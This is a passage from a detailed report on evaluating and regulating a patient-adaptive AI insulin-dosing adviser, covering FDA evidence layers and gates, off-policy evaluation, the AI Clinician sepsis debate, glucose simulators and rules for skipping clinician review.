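The maker would set the pass marks beforehand. Graders, including language models, would have to be independent of both the maker and the developer of the underlying model. Innolitics welcomes automated graders, but it has lobbied for them since 2024 and sells help building them. Public benchmarks have known weaknesses. The questions may have been in a model's training data, most models may already score near the top, or the cases may not resemble the device's patients.

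None of the ten elements deals directly with learning from one person's data, so the maker of a patient-adaptive system would have to add a test for it. The maker could let 200 copies of the adviser each learn from a different simulated patient for two months, then give every copy the same test. Every copy would have to pass, because an excellent average score could hide a copy that recommends more insulin as glucose falls.

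### Five ways to confirm the results in practice

A good exam result does not show how the device will perform with real users in a busy clinic. The FDA therefore proposes a second stage, *clinical confirmation*, and describes five methods. Innolitics ranks them by rising rigour and patient exposure:

1. **Retrospective evaluation:** the maker runs the device on data from past patients.
2. **Shadow deployment**, also called silent running: the device works on live patient data, but its outputs stay hidden from those giving care.
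3. **Standardised patient interactions:** trained actors play patients.
4. **Clinician adjudication:** clinicians judge the device's outputs on real cases, sometimes without knowing which outputs are the device's.
5. **Prospective study:** the device affects care and researchers follow what happens, sometimes in a randomised trial.

The ranking is approximate. Testing with actors puts no patient at risk, and clinicians can judge outputs from past records or from silent running. The methods also suit different questions. Only a prospective study can show what happens when patients take the adviser's doses, because in past records and in silent running patients took the doses their doctors chose. An adviser that learns during silent running would also learn from the doctors' doses, so its settings might differ from those it would reach by learning from its own.

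The FDA does not expect a prospective study for every device. Medical Device Network reports that makers evaluated many AI devices on the US market mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks. The FDA considers such tests useful as a baseline, but they are not designed to predict how a device behaves in a changing clinical environment.

Regulators have little precedent for generative devices. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* counts about 1,450 authorised AI devices, most cleared through the 510(k) route and apparently none generative. MedTech Dive also reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics disagrees and points to UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model for the conversation and combines it with a fixed protocol, under a clinician's supervision. The disagreement seems to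 be about what counts as a generative device. UpDoc is a helpful precedent for the insulin adviser if fixed code sets the adviser's doses, but much less helpful if a learned model does.

The maker also has to decide what to compare the device with. The FDA suggests the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or "a median clinician in practice". According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the agency is also asking about comparing it with a clinician and the device working as a team, or with the care a patient would get without the device, which might be delayed or absent. The choice can decide the result. Suppose 70% of patients reach their glucose target when a specialist adjusts the dose every week, 55% with the adviser and 40% in ordinary care. The adviser does worse than the specialist but much better than ordinary care, which is the more relevant comparison for patients who have no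 access to a specialist.

### Layers and gates for three versions of the adviser

The FDA has not said how much evidence each part of the grid would require. Covington points out that the agency also has not explained how the grid relates to the three legal risk classes for devices. A maker therefore has to work out and defend its own plan. The plan consists of *evidence layers*, which are stages of testing that each address a separate question, and *gates*, which are criteria that the maker sets in advance and must meet before starting the next layer.

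Consider three versions of the adviser:

- The **clinician version** shows a doctor the expected glucose at each permitted dose. It is informational and non-directive.
- The **patient version** tells the patient how much to inject. It is informational and action-directing.
- The **automatic version** sends the dose to a device that delivers it, without anyone's approval. It is action-taking and fully autonomous.

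A wrong dose does the same harm in all three, but the chance that someone catches it differs. Let e be the share of outputs that are unsafe and c the share of unsafe outputs that someone catches. The share of outputs that are unsafe and uncaught is then e(1 − c). Suppose the maker will tolerate one uncaught unsafe dose per 10,000 outputs, and that clinicians catch 90% of unsafe outputs while patients catch 50%.

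| Version | Caught (c) | Highest tolerable error rate (e) | Test cases needed, all error-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 90% | 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| Patient | 50% | 1 in 5,000 | about 15,000 |
| Automatic | 0% | 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

The last column follows from a standard rule. If the true error rate is e, the chance of seeing no error in n independent cases is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once n reaches about 3/e. After that many cases without an error, the maker can be fairly confident that the true rate is below e.

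The percentages caught are invented, and the maker of a real product would have to measure them. If the software's error rate is 1 in 1,000 and busy clinicians catch only half of the unsafe outputs, five unsafe doses per 10,000 outputs will get past them, five times what the maker planned for. For the clinician version, the maker therefore needs to test how well clinicians catch unsafe outputs, as well as testing the software.

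The cases also have to be independent, which is a serious problem for a system that learns. The maker might collect 30,000 recommendations from 300 patients, 100 from each. If most errors come from what the model has learned about a particular person, the evidence is closer to 300 independent cases than to 30,000, and 300 cases without an error only rule out an error rate above about 1 in 100. The maker cannot make up for having too few patients by following each one longer.

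A plan for the three versions could look like this. The thresholds are examples, and a real maker would have to justify each one.

| Evidence layer | Gate | Clinician | Patient | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | No learned copy breaks the envelope | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Past records | No unsafe output in the required number of cases | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Silent running | Missing data always trigger the fallback, and independent clinicians accept the outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
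| Planted errors | Clinicians reject at least 90% of deliberately wrong estimates | Yes | No | No |
| Actor patients | Everyone who describes a dangerous low reaches a clinician | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot with a clinician approving each dose | Clinicians overrule fewer than 1 dose in 100 | No | No | Yes |
| Pilot without that approval | Severe lows stay below a fixed limit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Randomised trial | Glucose improves on usual care, without more severe lows | No | Yes | Yes |

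Both pilots are *bounded*, meaning the maker limits the number of patients, the duration, the software's autonomy and the harm it will accept before stopping the pilot. The automatic version begins with a clinician approving every dose because its errors would otherwise reach the patient directly. The patient version could start the same way, but this would slow the pilot.

The layers that cannot harm anyone come first, so that the maker finds crude faults before they reach patients. If the adviser fails a gate, the maker has to correct the software and repeat any earlier layers that the change could affect. Setting the gates beforehand matters because a team that has spent two years on a product will be tempted to accept 1.3 overruled doses in 100 as close enough. A maker could also sell the clinician version while it tests the patient version, though telling patients what to inject would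 be a new intended use and need its own authorisation.

### Software outside device law

Some clinical software needs no FDA review because US law excludes certain *clinical decision support* from the definition of a device. The FDA updated its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026. Arnold & Porter explains that the agency considers whether the software supports a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it, and whether the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. The exclusion does not cover software for patients, or software that analyses medical images, signals or patterns of measurements from a sensor.

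Only the clinician version of the adviser could qualify for the exemption from device law. If it applies a published formula to a few finger-prick readings and shows the calculation, a doctor can check it, and it may well be exempt. If it reads a continuous glucose monitor, it probably counts as a device. A personal model with thousands of learned parameters probably would too, because no doctor can review how it reached its estimate. Makers whose systems adapt more closely to each patient are therefore likely to lose the exemption.

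The discussion paper does not change this policy, and the risk grid does not determine whether something is a device. Some documentation tools may not be devices either. Crowell & Moring still advises companies to check again if they think their generative tools are exempt, especially if the tools give patients health information or could foreseeably direct them to a specific action.

### Europe, the United Kingdom and Japan

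The European Union sets the level of evidence mainly by device class. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It moves up to IIb if a wrong decision could seriously damage someone's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Severe low glucose can do either, so the adviser would belong in IIb or III.

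Under this rule, the class depends on the harm a decision could do, not on who reads the output. The clinician and patient versions could therefore be in the same class, whereas the FDA's grid separates them. The automatic version is probably in class III, because a separate rule puts closed-loop treatment systems there. Makers of class III devices generally must conduct a clinical investigation, with some exceptions. Makers of lower-class devices still need a clinical evaluation, but they can often rely more on existing data.

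The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems include managing risks, controlling the quality of training data, keeping logs and allowing for human oversight. An AI medical device counts as high-risk if it needs a notified body's assessment, so the adviser would be covered. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, including the triage of emergency patients, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

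Those duties may never apply to the adviser directly. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the device regulation that would put some software into lower classes. It would also move medical devices to a part of the AI Act where the high-risk duties apply only through the rules for each product's sector. Until the revision is settled, the safest course for a maker planning a trial is to design it for the higher class, since the evidence would still be useful if the software ended up in a lower one.

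In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) still applies regulations from 2002, which put much medical software in the lowest class, where makers certify their own products. The agency has long planned to raise the requirements. Its AI Airlock, which opened in 2024, lets selected makers work with regulators on how to test difficult products, but taking part does not authorise a product. The Airlock could be a good place to agree on gates for a patient-adaptive system before an expensive trial begins. In September 2025 the MHRA also set up a National Commission to recommend a new framework for AI in healthcare. At a conference in Boston, British and American officials discussed rules better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

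Japan lets makers of medical software seek approval in two steps. The first approval can rest on more limited evidence, such as performance tests that make a clinical benefit plausible, but it allows only correspondingly limited claims. The maker then collects data from use and applies for a second approval with fuller claims. The adviser might first enter the market as software that estimates a patient's glucose at different doses, and later as software that improves glucose control. The FDA is considering a similar approach, accepting more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. An advantage of Japan's version is that doctors can tell from the approved claims what the maker has not yet proved.

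### Disputes over the FDA's approach

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's news report *GenAI*. The comments came from patients, providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

The comparison with doctors is disputed because states, not the FDA, license doctors and oversee their practice. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job and worry about confusion among regulators.

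Lenz sees less of a problem with the tests before approval, but thinks the FDA may need new powers for the monitoring afterwards. Benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for verification and validation, which device makers already carry out, and both appear to fit existing processes. The example of the insulin adviser supports this view, since the FDA already reviews software that calculates insulin doses. The legal objection is stronger for a system that diagnoses and prescribes across much of medicine, because its intended use would resemble a doctor's scope of practice.

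The argument over the FDA's powers began before the discussion paper. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, reported that AdvaMed, which lobbies for device makers, considered the existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the FDA to update its pathways.

Lenz also notes that makers are supposed to derive their pass marks from a written specification of what the device should do, but that the FDA does not explain how to write one for a device whose outputs vary. The envelope fills part of this gap for the adviser's doses, but it does not specify what a good conversation with a patient would be.

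The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation, supports the two axes but does not want the grid to become an unofficial classification system that decides which approval route a device must take. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because two makers could place similar devices differently. It also fears that sharp borders between regions of the grid would lead makers to design around them instead of reducing risk. This concern is reasonable, and one remedy is to let the amount of evidence rise gradually with the share of errors that nobody catches, as in the calculation for the three advisers. The sharpest border would remain, however, because it is set by law. A clinician version needs no FDA review if it narrowly qualifies as decision support, but it needs an application if it narrowly fails to qualify.

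The Chamber objects to treating software as riskier simply because patients use it. It contrasts a tool that prepares questions for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. The patient version of the adviser also belongs high on the grid by this standard, since the patient may inject the dose the same evening. The Chamber also rejects broad claims of "competency", which could suggest that a device has human-like abilities, and prefers tests of specific tasks. The Chamber and the FDA may differ little in practice, because the FDA would choose the benchmarking elements according to each device's intended use.

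Provider groups are more concerned with who is responsible. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that they want the FDA to hold developers accountable for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their products. This argument is convincing for the adviser's error rate, which only the developer can measure properly, but less so for the share of errors that clinicians catch. A clinic that gives each doctor ten seconds per patient will catch fewer errors than the developer's study predicted, and the developer cannot change the clinic's staffing.

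Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, has proposed a separate regime for models built in academic hospitals. These hospitals have the patient records, and their staff can follow up the patients. A full application may be excessive for a model the hospital never intends to sell. But a frail patient who gets too much insulin is in the same danger whoever wrote the software. A hospital that tests its own model on its own wards also lacks independence, and may have too few patients to find rare errors.

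EU law already has a limited exemption of this kind. A health institution may make devices for its own use under lighter rules if no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs, but it may not transfer those devices to another organisation. An American regime would need a similar limit on transfers, because a model that works for one hospital's patients may fail elsewhere. For the insulin adviser, the hospital could reasonably skip some of the paperwork, but it would still need outside reviewers to check the gates and partner hospitals to supply enough patients.

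## Testing on past records and simulated patients

A maker can run the insulin adviser on the records of thousands of past patients without putting any of them at risk. This tests how the software copes with real, untidy data and whether independent experts would accept its doses. But the patients took the doses their doctors chose, so the test can't show how they would have fared on the software's. Statistical methods and simulated patients can fill part of this gap, though less than some published results suggest.

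### Replaying each patient's history

To test a locked product, the maker runs it on a set of cases and counts the errors. The adviser offers no single model to test in this way, because each patient's copy keeps changing. The maker has to test the rule that produces the configurations, and can do so by *replay*. Each past patient gets a fresh copy of the adviser, which works through that patient's record in time order:

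1. The copy receives only what a doctor could have known on the first day, and recommends a dose.
2. The tester saves the recommendation and the settings behind it.
3. The copy receives the next three days of readings and actual doses, updates its personal model and recommends again. This repeats until the record ends.

The order matters because the system could otherwise receive information before it was available. A laboratory result, for example, has to appear at the time the laboratory reported it, not when the nurse drew the blood. In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a diagnostic system on patients with liver cancer. They cut off each record at the last second of the day before the biopsy or treatment, because the pathology report could otherwise have revealed the diagnosis.

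As in silent running, a replayed copy learns from the doctor's doses, not its own. If the doctor kept a patient on 14 units, the copy never learns how that patient responds to 20.

Testers need to break down the results by configuration as well as by patient group, because a low average error rate could hide a high one among, say, patients whose configurations settle near the cap. Every patient may end up with a different configuration, so testers have to group similar ones, for instance by learned dose or number of updates.

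Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, found such a pattern in their system, which recommends fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 6,928 past patients, they estimated that the system's choices were 2.97 points better than the doctors' on a scale that combines survival with changes in severity. In complex cases, where the reasonable treatments differed widely, they estimated that its choices were 1.43 points worse than the doctors'. That 1.43-point gap could be due to chance, but the drop compared with the other patients was statistically significant. The system did about as well in the sickest patients as in the rest, so the problem seems to have been the complexity of the cases, which are also the ones where doctors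 most want help, rather than their severity.

Small groups limit what a tester can conclude. If 3,000 patients are split into 30 groups of 100, a group with no observed errors could still have a true error rate of 3%.

The maker should also check whether personal doses are worthwhile. Xi, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies*, recommend first testing whether a treatment's effect differs between patients, and stopping if there is no credible sign that it does. If there is, the analyst builds an individual rule and judges it on patients it was not built from, with a limit on the share of treated patients who gain too little. In their example, an HIV trial, the effect appeared to vary across the population, but the variation did not yield a useful rule for individuals. The maker of the adviser can compare its personal model with one common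 formula. If the model does no better than the formula on new patients, there is no reason to accept the added risk of letting it learn.

### Separate data, outside hospitals and repeated runs

Testing the adviser requires two kinds of separation between training and test data. First, the test must exclude anyone whose records were used to develop the parts shared by all patients, such as the starting model or the learning rule. Second, each patient's copy of the adviser may learn from that patient's earlier readings to make later recommendations, but later readings must never be used to train a copy that is tested on earlier ones.

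The test should also include hospitals that supplied no training data. Researchers once examined whether the AI Clinician, a sepsis model trained on intensive-care records, would work in emergency departments. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning in healthcare, reports that fewer than 1% of the patients there had complete data by the sixth hour. A model that is accurate in intensive care can therefore lack most of the data it needs in an emergency department.

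Some results depend on chance during training. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) sorted sepsis patients into 100 groups by their current measurements and learned a treatment rule from the groups. They repeated the process four times on the same data, changing only the random starting point of the sorting. The new rules agreed with the first on 26% of treatment choices. The maker of the adviser should retrain it from several starting points and compare the doses it recommends. If a language model is involved, the maker should also run each case several times.

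Public benchmarks also risk *contamination*, meaning that a language model's training data may have included the cases and their answers. A high score would then partly measure memory. The maker can guard against this by testing on private cases or on cases recorded after the model's training ended. Another check is to change a detail that should change the answer, such as a patient's kidney function, and see whether the recommendation changes.

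Research teams can also contaminate a benchmark by choosing methods that happen to do well on it. Much of the work on sepsis relies on MIMIC, a research database of patients from one Boston hospital. Qiu and colleagues used two benchmarks derived from it and found 88 hospital stays that appeared in both. Their conclusions held without the duplicates, but two benchmarks from one hospital are weaker evidence than two from different hospitals.

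### Estimating the effect of treatments nobody gave

*Off-policy evaluation* uses records of past care to estimate the outcomes of a new treatment rule. It gives more weight to patients who received the treatment the new rule would have chosen. Gottesman and colleagues describe a method for doing this called *importance sampling*.

Let b(a | s) be the probability that past doctors chose treatment a for a patient in state s, and e(a | s) the probability under the new rule. The probability of a patient's whole history is a product of two kinds of terms: the probability of each treatment, and the probability of each response by the body. The second kind is the same under both rules, provided that s contains everything relevant. In the ratio of the two probabilities it cancels, which leaves the patient's statistical weight, W:

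W = [e(a₁ | s₁) / b(a₁ | s₁)] × [e(a₂ | s₂) / b(a₂ | s₂)] × … for every decision

If R is the patient's outcome, the average of W × R over all the records estimates the average outcome under the new rule. Suppose doctors raised the insulin dose in 40% of similar patients and the new rule would do so in 80%. A patient whose dose went up counts double (0.8/0.4), and one whose dose stayed the same counts a third (0.2/0.6). A patient whose dose went up twice in a row counts four times (2 × 2).

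The weights soon become very uneven. The *effective sample size* measures how many equally weighted patients would carry about the same information:

effective sample size = (sum of W)² / (sum of W²)

Suppose researchers use 10,000 records with ten decisions each to test a new rule that always picks one particular dose, and past doctors had a 50% chance of picking that dose each time. A patient who matches the rule at all ten decisions gets a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and everyone else gets zero. About 10,000/1,024, or roughly ten patients, match throughout. The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, which is about (10 × 1,024)²/(10 × 1,024²) = 10.

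The adviser makes 20 decisions in two months, which makes matters worse:

| Chance of matching past care at each decision | Usable patients out of 10,000, ten decisions | Usable patients out of 10,000, 20 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0.01 |
| 80% | 1,074 | 115 |
| 90% | 3,487 | 1,216 |

Past records are most informative about rules that closely resemble past care. Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to stay close to what doctors already do, and to look for the best of the decisions doctors made rather than a strategy nobody tried. This restriction is awkward for a patient-adaptive system, whose purpose is to find doses that doctors would have missed.

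The adviser has an advantage over a sepsis system because glucose readings follow every dose, whereas the outcome that matters in sepsis may come only after many decisions. The maker can therefore estimate the effect of a single dose change over the next three days, and a 50% match leaves 5,000 usable patients for that estimate. But long-acting insulin builds up over several days, and a short window would miss part of the buildup.

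The weights also depend on b, the probability that doctors would make each choice, which nobody recorded and analysts must estimate. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) compares four models for estimating it in sepsis. A more serious problem is that doctors act on things that never enter the record. A doctor may hold back insulin because a patient lives alone and often forgets to eat. If the database contains neither fact, analysts will mistake the effects of differences between patients for effects of the dose.

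### The AI Clinician and its critics

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, published by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues in November 2018, is the best-known attempt to learn treatment from records. They trained the AI Clinician on 17,083 intensive-care admissions from MIMIC. Every four hours, it placed each patient in one of 750 states and chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. It used *reinforcement learning*, in which software learns the sequence of actions that leads to the highest total reward. In this case, the reward was for survival.

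Komorowski and colleagues then evaluated the AI Clinician on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals. On a scale from −100 to 100, the AI Clinician had an estimated value of 84.5, and the doctors 56.9. If a survivor counts as 100 and a death as −100, those values correspond to a mortality of about 8% and 22%. That reduction is suspiciously large for better dosing of two familiar treatments. The researchers also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were closest to the recommended ones.

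Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's developers, had described weaknesses in both kinds of evidence six months earlier. On similar sepsis data, only 25 of 3,855 test patients had a weight above zero under a learned rule. Those 25 averaged 3.7 four-hour periods in intensive care, compared with 13 for the whole group. One version of importance sampling ranked a policy of never giving either treatment above all the others, because it judged that policy using only patients who had received neither treatment, and they were less sick to begin with.

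The link between matching doses and low mortality proved just as unreliable. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same curve for a rule that picked doses at random and for one that never treated anyone, and in both cases mortality was lowest where the dose given matched the rule's. Very sick patients receive high doses and often die, so their doses are far from what almost any rule would recommend.

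Early in 2019 Jeter and colleagues criticised the AI Clinician, partly because a policy of giving no treatment often appeared to do better than the doctors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that this result came from comparing healthy patients with everyone else. They argued that the AI Clinician did not benefit in the same way, because it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. In over two thirds of the patient states, more than 5% of past decisions had matched its choice. They also stressed that the system was nowhere near ready to be a medical device.

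The reply correctly states that the AI Clinician differs from a policy of no treatment. But the average dose it recommends does not show which patients have the most weight in the estimate. Only the distribution of the weights would show that. A choice that 5% of doctors made is common enough to learn something from, but few patients will have received such choices at every step. The reply also reports that the underlying model predicted a mortality of 22.47%, against an actual 22.5%. That simulation followed the doctors' treatments, so it provides little evidence about the effect of the AI Clinician's.

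In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) later studied the narrower question of when to add a second drug, vasopressin. They learned a rule for this decision and checked it on 10,217 patients from 227 outside hospitals. The rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of them, while doctors gave it to 31%. When care agreed with the rule, the adjusted odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower. The many outside hospitals and the single yes-or-no decision make this evidence stronger than the evidence for the AI Clinician. But the rule is far from past care because it would almost triple the drug's use, and doctors may have had unrecorded reasons to withhold it. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, pointed out that the study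 does not show that reinforcement learning leads to better decisions than clinicians make.

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) shows how an apparent gain can disappear. Rhee trained software to choose drugs against blood clots, using the records of 44,894 stroke patients in a Korean registry. The effective sample size was only about 94 patients, or 0.21% of the total. Rhee therefore relied on *fitted Q-evaluation*, which trains a separate model to predict the outcome of following the software's choices from each point onwards. This method uses all the records, but it has to extrapolate where doctors rarely chose the treatment in question.

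By this method, the software seemed to beat the doctors by 0.0101 points, with a p-value of 0.0002. The score was based largely on disability after three months, which depends heavily on the stroke's initial severity. When Rhee subtracted the outcome predicted from each patient's condition on admission, the gain shrank to 0.0025 points and could easily have been chance. A standard check for unrecorded differences between patients had missed the problem because severity was recorded and affected the result through the score itself. The subtraction may also remove some real benefit, and Rhee treats it as a stress test, so the study does not prove that the software is useless.

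Newer models have not solved the shortage of matching patients. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Lee et al., 2026) used a language model to choose sepsis treatments and tested it on 500 patients, but the effective sample size was 1.9. The weighted estimate therefore provides almost no information, though Lee et al. note that this figure does not apply to their fitted Q-evaluation.

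Even a good estimate of the software's own choices would not predict what doctors do with them. Sivaraman and colleagues gave 228 physicians complex sepsis cases. Those who saw a single recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, although always following the software would have led to an optimal choice 31.8% of the time. Physicians without advice chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time, and the difference from the advised group was not statistically significant.

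### Simulated patients

In a simulator, a virtual patient takes the recommended dose, and a computer calculates the effect on their glucose. The best-known example is the UVA/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator, from the universities of Virginia and Padua. The FDA accepted it in 2008 as a substitute for animal trials of automated insulin controllers, according to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, a review from September 2026. Makers still had to test their controllers in people.

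The simulator contains 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors* explains that 13 differential equations describe how glucose, insulin and the hormone glucagon change over time, and that 36 parameters distinguish one virtual patient from another. The developers drew these parameters from distributions that describe real people with type 1 diabetes. The simulator also imitates the errors of glucose sensors and insulin pumps.

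Simulated patients have a major advantage over past records for testing a system that learns, because each copy of the system learns from the results of its own doses. The tester can then put the same virtual patient on a standard dosing schedule and compare. Simulation is also fast. *Diabetes Technology*, a 2012 review, reports that simulating one day for one patient takes less than two seconds, so two months for all 300 patients would take about ten hours. The same review warns that good results in simulation do not guarantee good results in people. Simulation is better for ruling out bad designs and trying extreme situations.

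The 2008 version of the simulator underestimated low blood glucose, the main danger of insulin, as *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* reports. In 2013 the developers changed how insulin acts at low glucose and added the body's glucagon response. Both versions produced the same glucose curve for a given meal at breakfast and at dinner. According to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, the 2017 version added changes in insulin sensitivity during the day and the rise in glucose that many people have around dawn. Physical activity is still missing, according to *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients*, so a controller could pass every simulated test and still cause low blood glucose during a long bike ride.

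*In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* describes the most relevant extension for the insulin adviser, a model of long-acting insulins. But that model covers type 1 diabetes, and the adviser is for type 2, in which most people still make some insulin and respond to it less. The maker would need a simulator validated for type 2, and would have to add missed injections, courses of steroids and wrongly entered weights, since these cause many of the dangers the adviser has to handle.

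Repeating simulations does not add new kinds of patients, so a thousand runs on each of 300 virtual patients still provide evidence about only 300 sets of parameters. Some developers test on far fewer patients. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, from January 2026, tested its controller in an open-source version of the simulator on 20 virtual patients, enough to find crude faults but not rare ones.

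Regulators judge whether a simulator is credible for a particular purpose. The FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) sets out a risk-based framework for models built on physics or biological mechanisms. It draws on V&V 40, an engineering standard. The maker states the question the simulation should answer and how much the decision depends on the simulation. The worse the consequences of a wrong answer, the more evidence the maker needs that the code solves the equations correctly and that the results match data from real patients.

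The UVA/Padova simulator might therefore be credible for showing that a controller stops insulin when glucose falls, but not for showing that the controller is safe during exercise. Lenz (2022), in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, quotes the FDA's complaint that submissions often lack a clear rationale for why a model is credible in its context. The framework does not cover standalone machine-learning models, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*. A neural network trained to imitate patients would need a different justification.

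### Certifying which outputs may skip review

Past cases can also help a hospital decide which outputs clinicians need to check. Qiu and colleagues developed a method for this and tested it on 1,605 cases. A small language model, running on the hospital's own computers, questions a simulated patient, orders tests and proposes a diagnosis. The same model then receives only the evidence it collected, without its diagnosis or reasoning, and rates how sufficient that evidence is on a five-level scale. The highest-scoring half of the cases may skip review.

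Before using the method, the hospital tries it on 120 to 300 of its own past cases and fixes the cut-off score. It then tests up to three options in turn:

1. Accept the high-scoring half after a single run.
2. If that is not reliable enough, run every case five times and accept those with the most consistent diagnoses.
3. If that also fails, send every case to a clinician.

An option passes only if the hospital can be 95% confident that at least 95% of the accepted diagnoses are correct. Qiu and colleagues calculate this with the Wilson lower bound. If p is the share of correct diagnoses among n accepted cases and z = 1.645, the bound is

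[p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With 150 accepted cases, the system passes with three errors (a bound of 95.1%) but fails with four (94.2%). With 60 accepted cases, it fails with just one error. A small hospital will therefore often have to review everything, even if the system works well there.

On 551 common emergencies, the model was right in 84% of all cases and in 98.9% of the half that the method accepted. For 599 patients with acute abdominal pain, a single run was usually not reliable enough, so the method moved on to five. In one patient with gallstones, all five runs found the same ultrasound results, but one diagnosed biliary colic and the other four correctly diagnosed an inflamed gallbladder. Repeated runs can catch this kind of unstable judgement, but they could not help with 274 cases from many specialties, where the model often lacked the necessary skill.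 The method sent all 274 to clinicians.

Qiu and colleagues repeated the procedure on 200 random splits of each set of cases and counted how often an option passed on the first part of the data but fell below 95% on the rest. This false certification happened in 0% to 3.5% of splits, depending on the setting. The rate rose to 22.5% when they hid the radiologists' conclusions in the liver-cancer records and loosened the confidence level to about 84%.

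They warn that a hospital cannot use another hospital's cut-off score without calibrating it on its own cases. In the main liver-cancer group of 181 patients, all the accepted cases had the more common of two cancers. Accuracy among the accepted cases fell from 98.9% to 88.3% in a larger group with more of the rarer cancer. A hospital that sees more patients with the rarer cancer could therefore miss far more of those cases if it adopted a cut-off score that looked excellent elsewhere.

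One weakness of the study is that the same small model usually played the patient, the doctor, the assessor of the evidence and the judge of the final diagnosis, although a larger model agreed with 99.5% of its verdicts on the emergency cases. The method also suits diagnosis better than treatment, because past records can show the diagnosis but not the outcome of a dose that nobody gave. A 5% error rate is also much too high for insulin, since the acceptable rate for the patient version of the adviser is about one unsafe output in 5,000.

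### A gate for the insulin adviser

A gate for the patient version could combine replay with simulation. The figures are again only examples.

| Test | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Replay at outside hospitals | Clinicians find no unsafe dose among 15,000 recommendations, one chosen at random from each of 15,000 patients |
| Limits | No recommendation in any replay breaks the envelope, even when data are missing or garbled |
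| Groups | Every patient group and every band of learned doses includes at least 300 of these patients |
| Repeated training | Five retrainings from different random starts agree to within 2 units in 99% of cases |
| Simulated type 2 patients | No virtual patient has more severe lows than on a standard dosing schedule |

The clinicians who review the cases should be independent of the maker and see only what was known on the day. At two minutes a case, 15,000 reviews would take 500 hours, a modest amount of work compared with a trial. Groups with fewer than 300 patients would stay outside the intended use until the maker has more data.

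Clinicians can also check the adviser's recommendations against what later happened to the patient. Suppose a patient took 14 units and had a low within three days, and the adviser had recommended 16. Even without statistical weights, clinicians can see that the higher dose would very probably have made the low worse. Some of these lows will come from a skipped meal that nobody could have foreseen, so the clinicians should examine each case before counting the recommendation as an error.

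The gate does not require better glucose control. The maker can report an off-policy estimate together with its effective sample size, but the randomised trial has to show the benefit. If the adviser fails the gate, the maker should test the corrected version on patients from other hospitals, because results from the first 15,000 patients will have influenced the correction.

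## Silent running, actor patients and clinician review

By the time researchers receive a hospital's past records, staff have filled in many of the gaps that existed when a doctor had to decide, so software tested on those records has information the doctor lacked. Silent running avoids this by testing the software on live data as they arrive, with its recommendations hidden. But the software then can't question patients, and the test can't show how its advice would have worked. Makers can partly address these limits by having trained actors talk to the software and independent clinicians judge its recommendations.

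### How a silent run works

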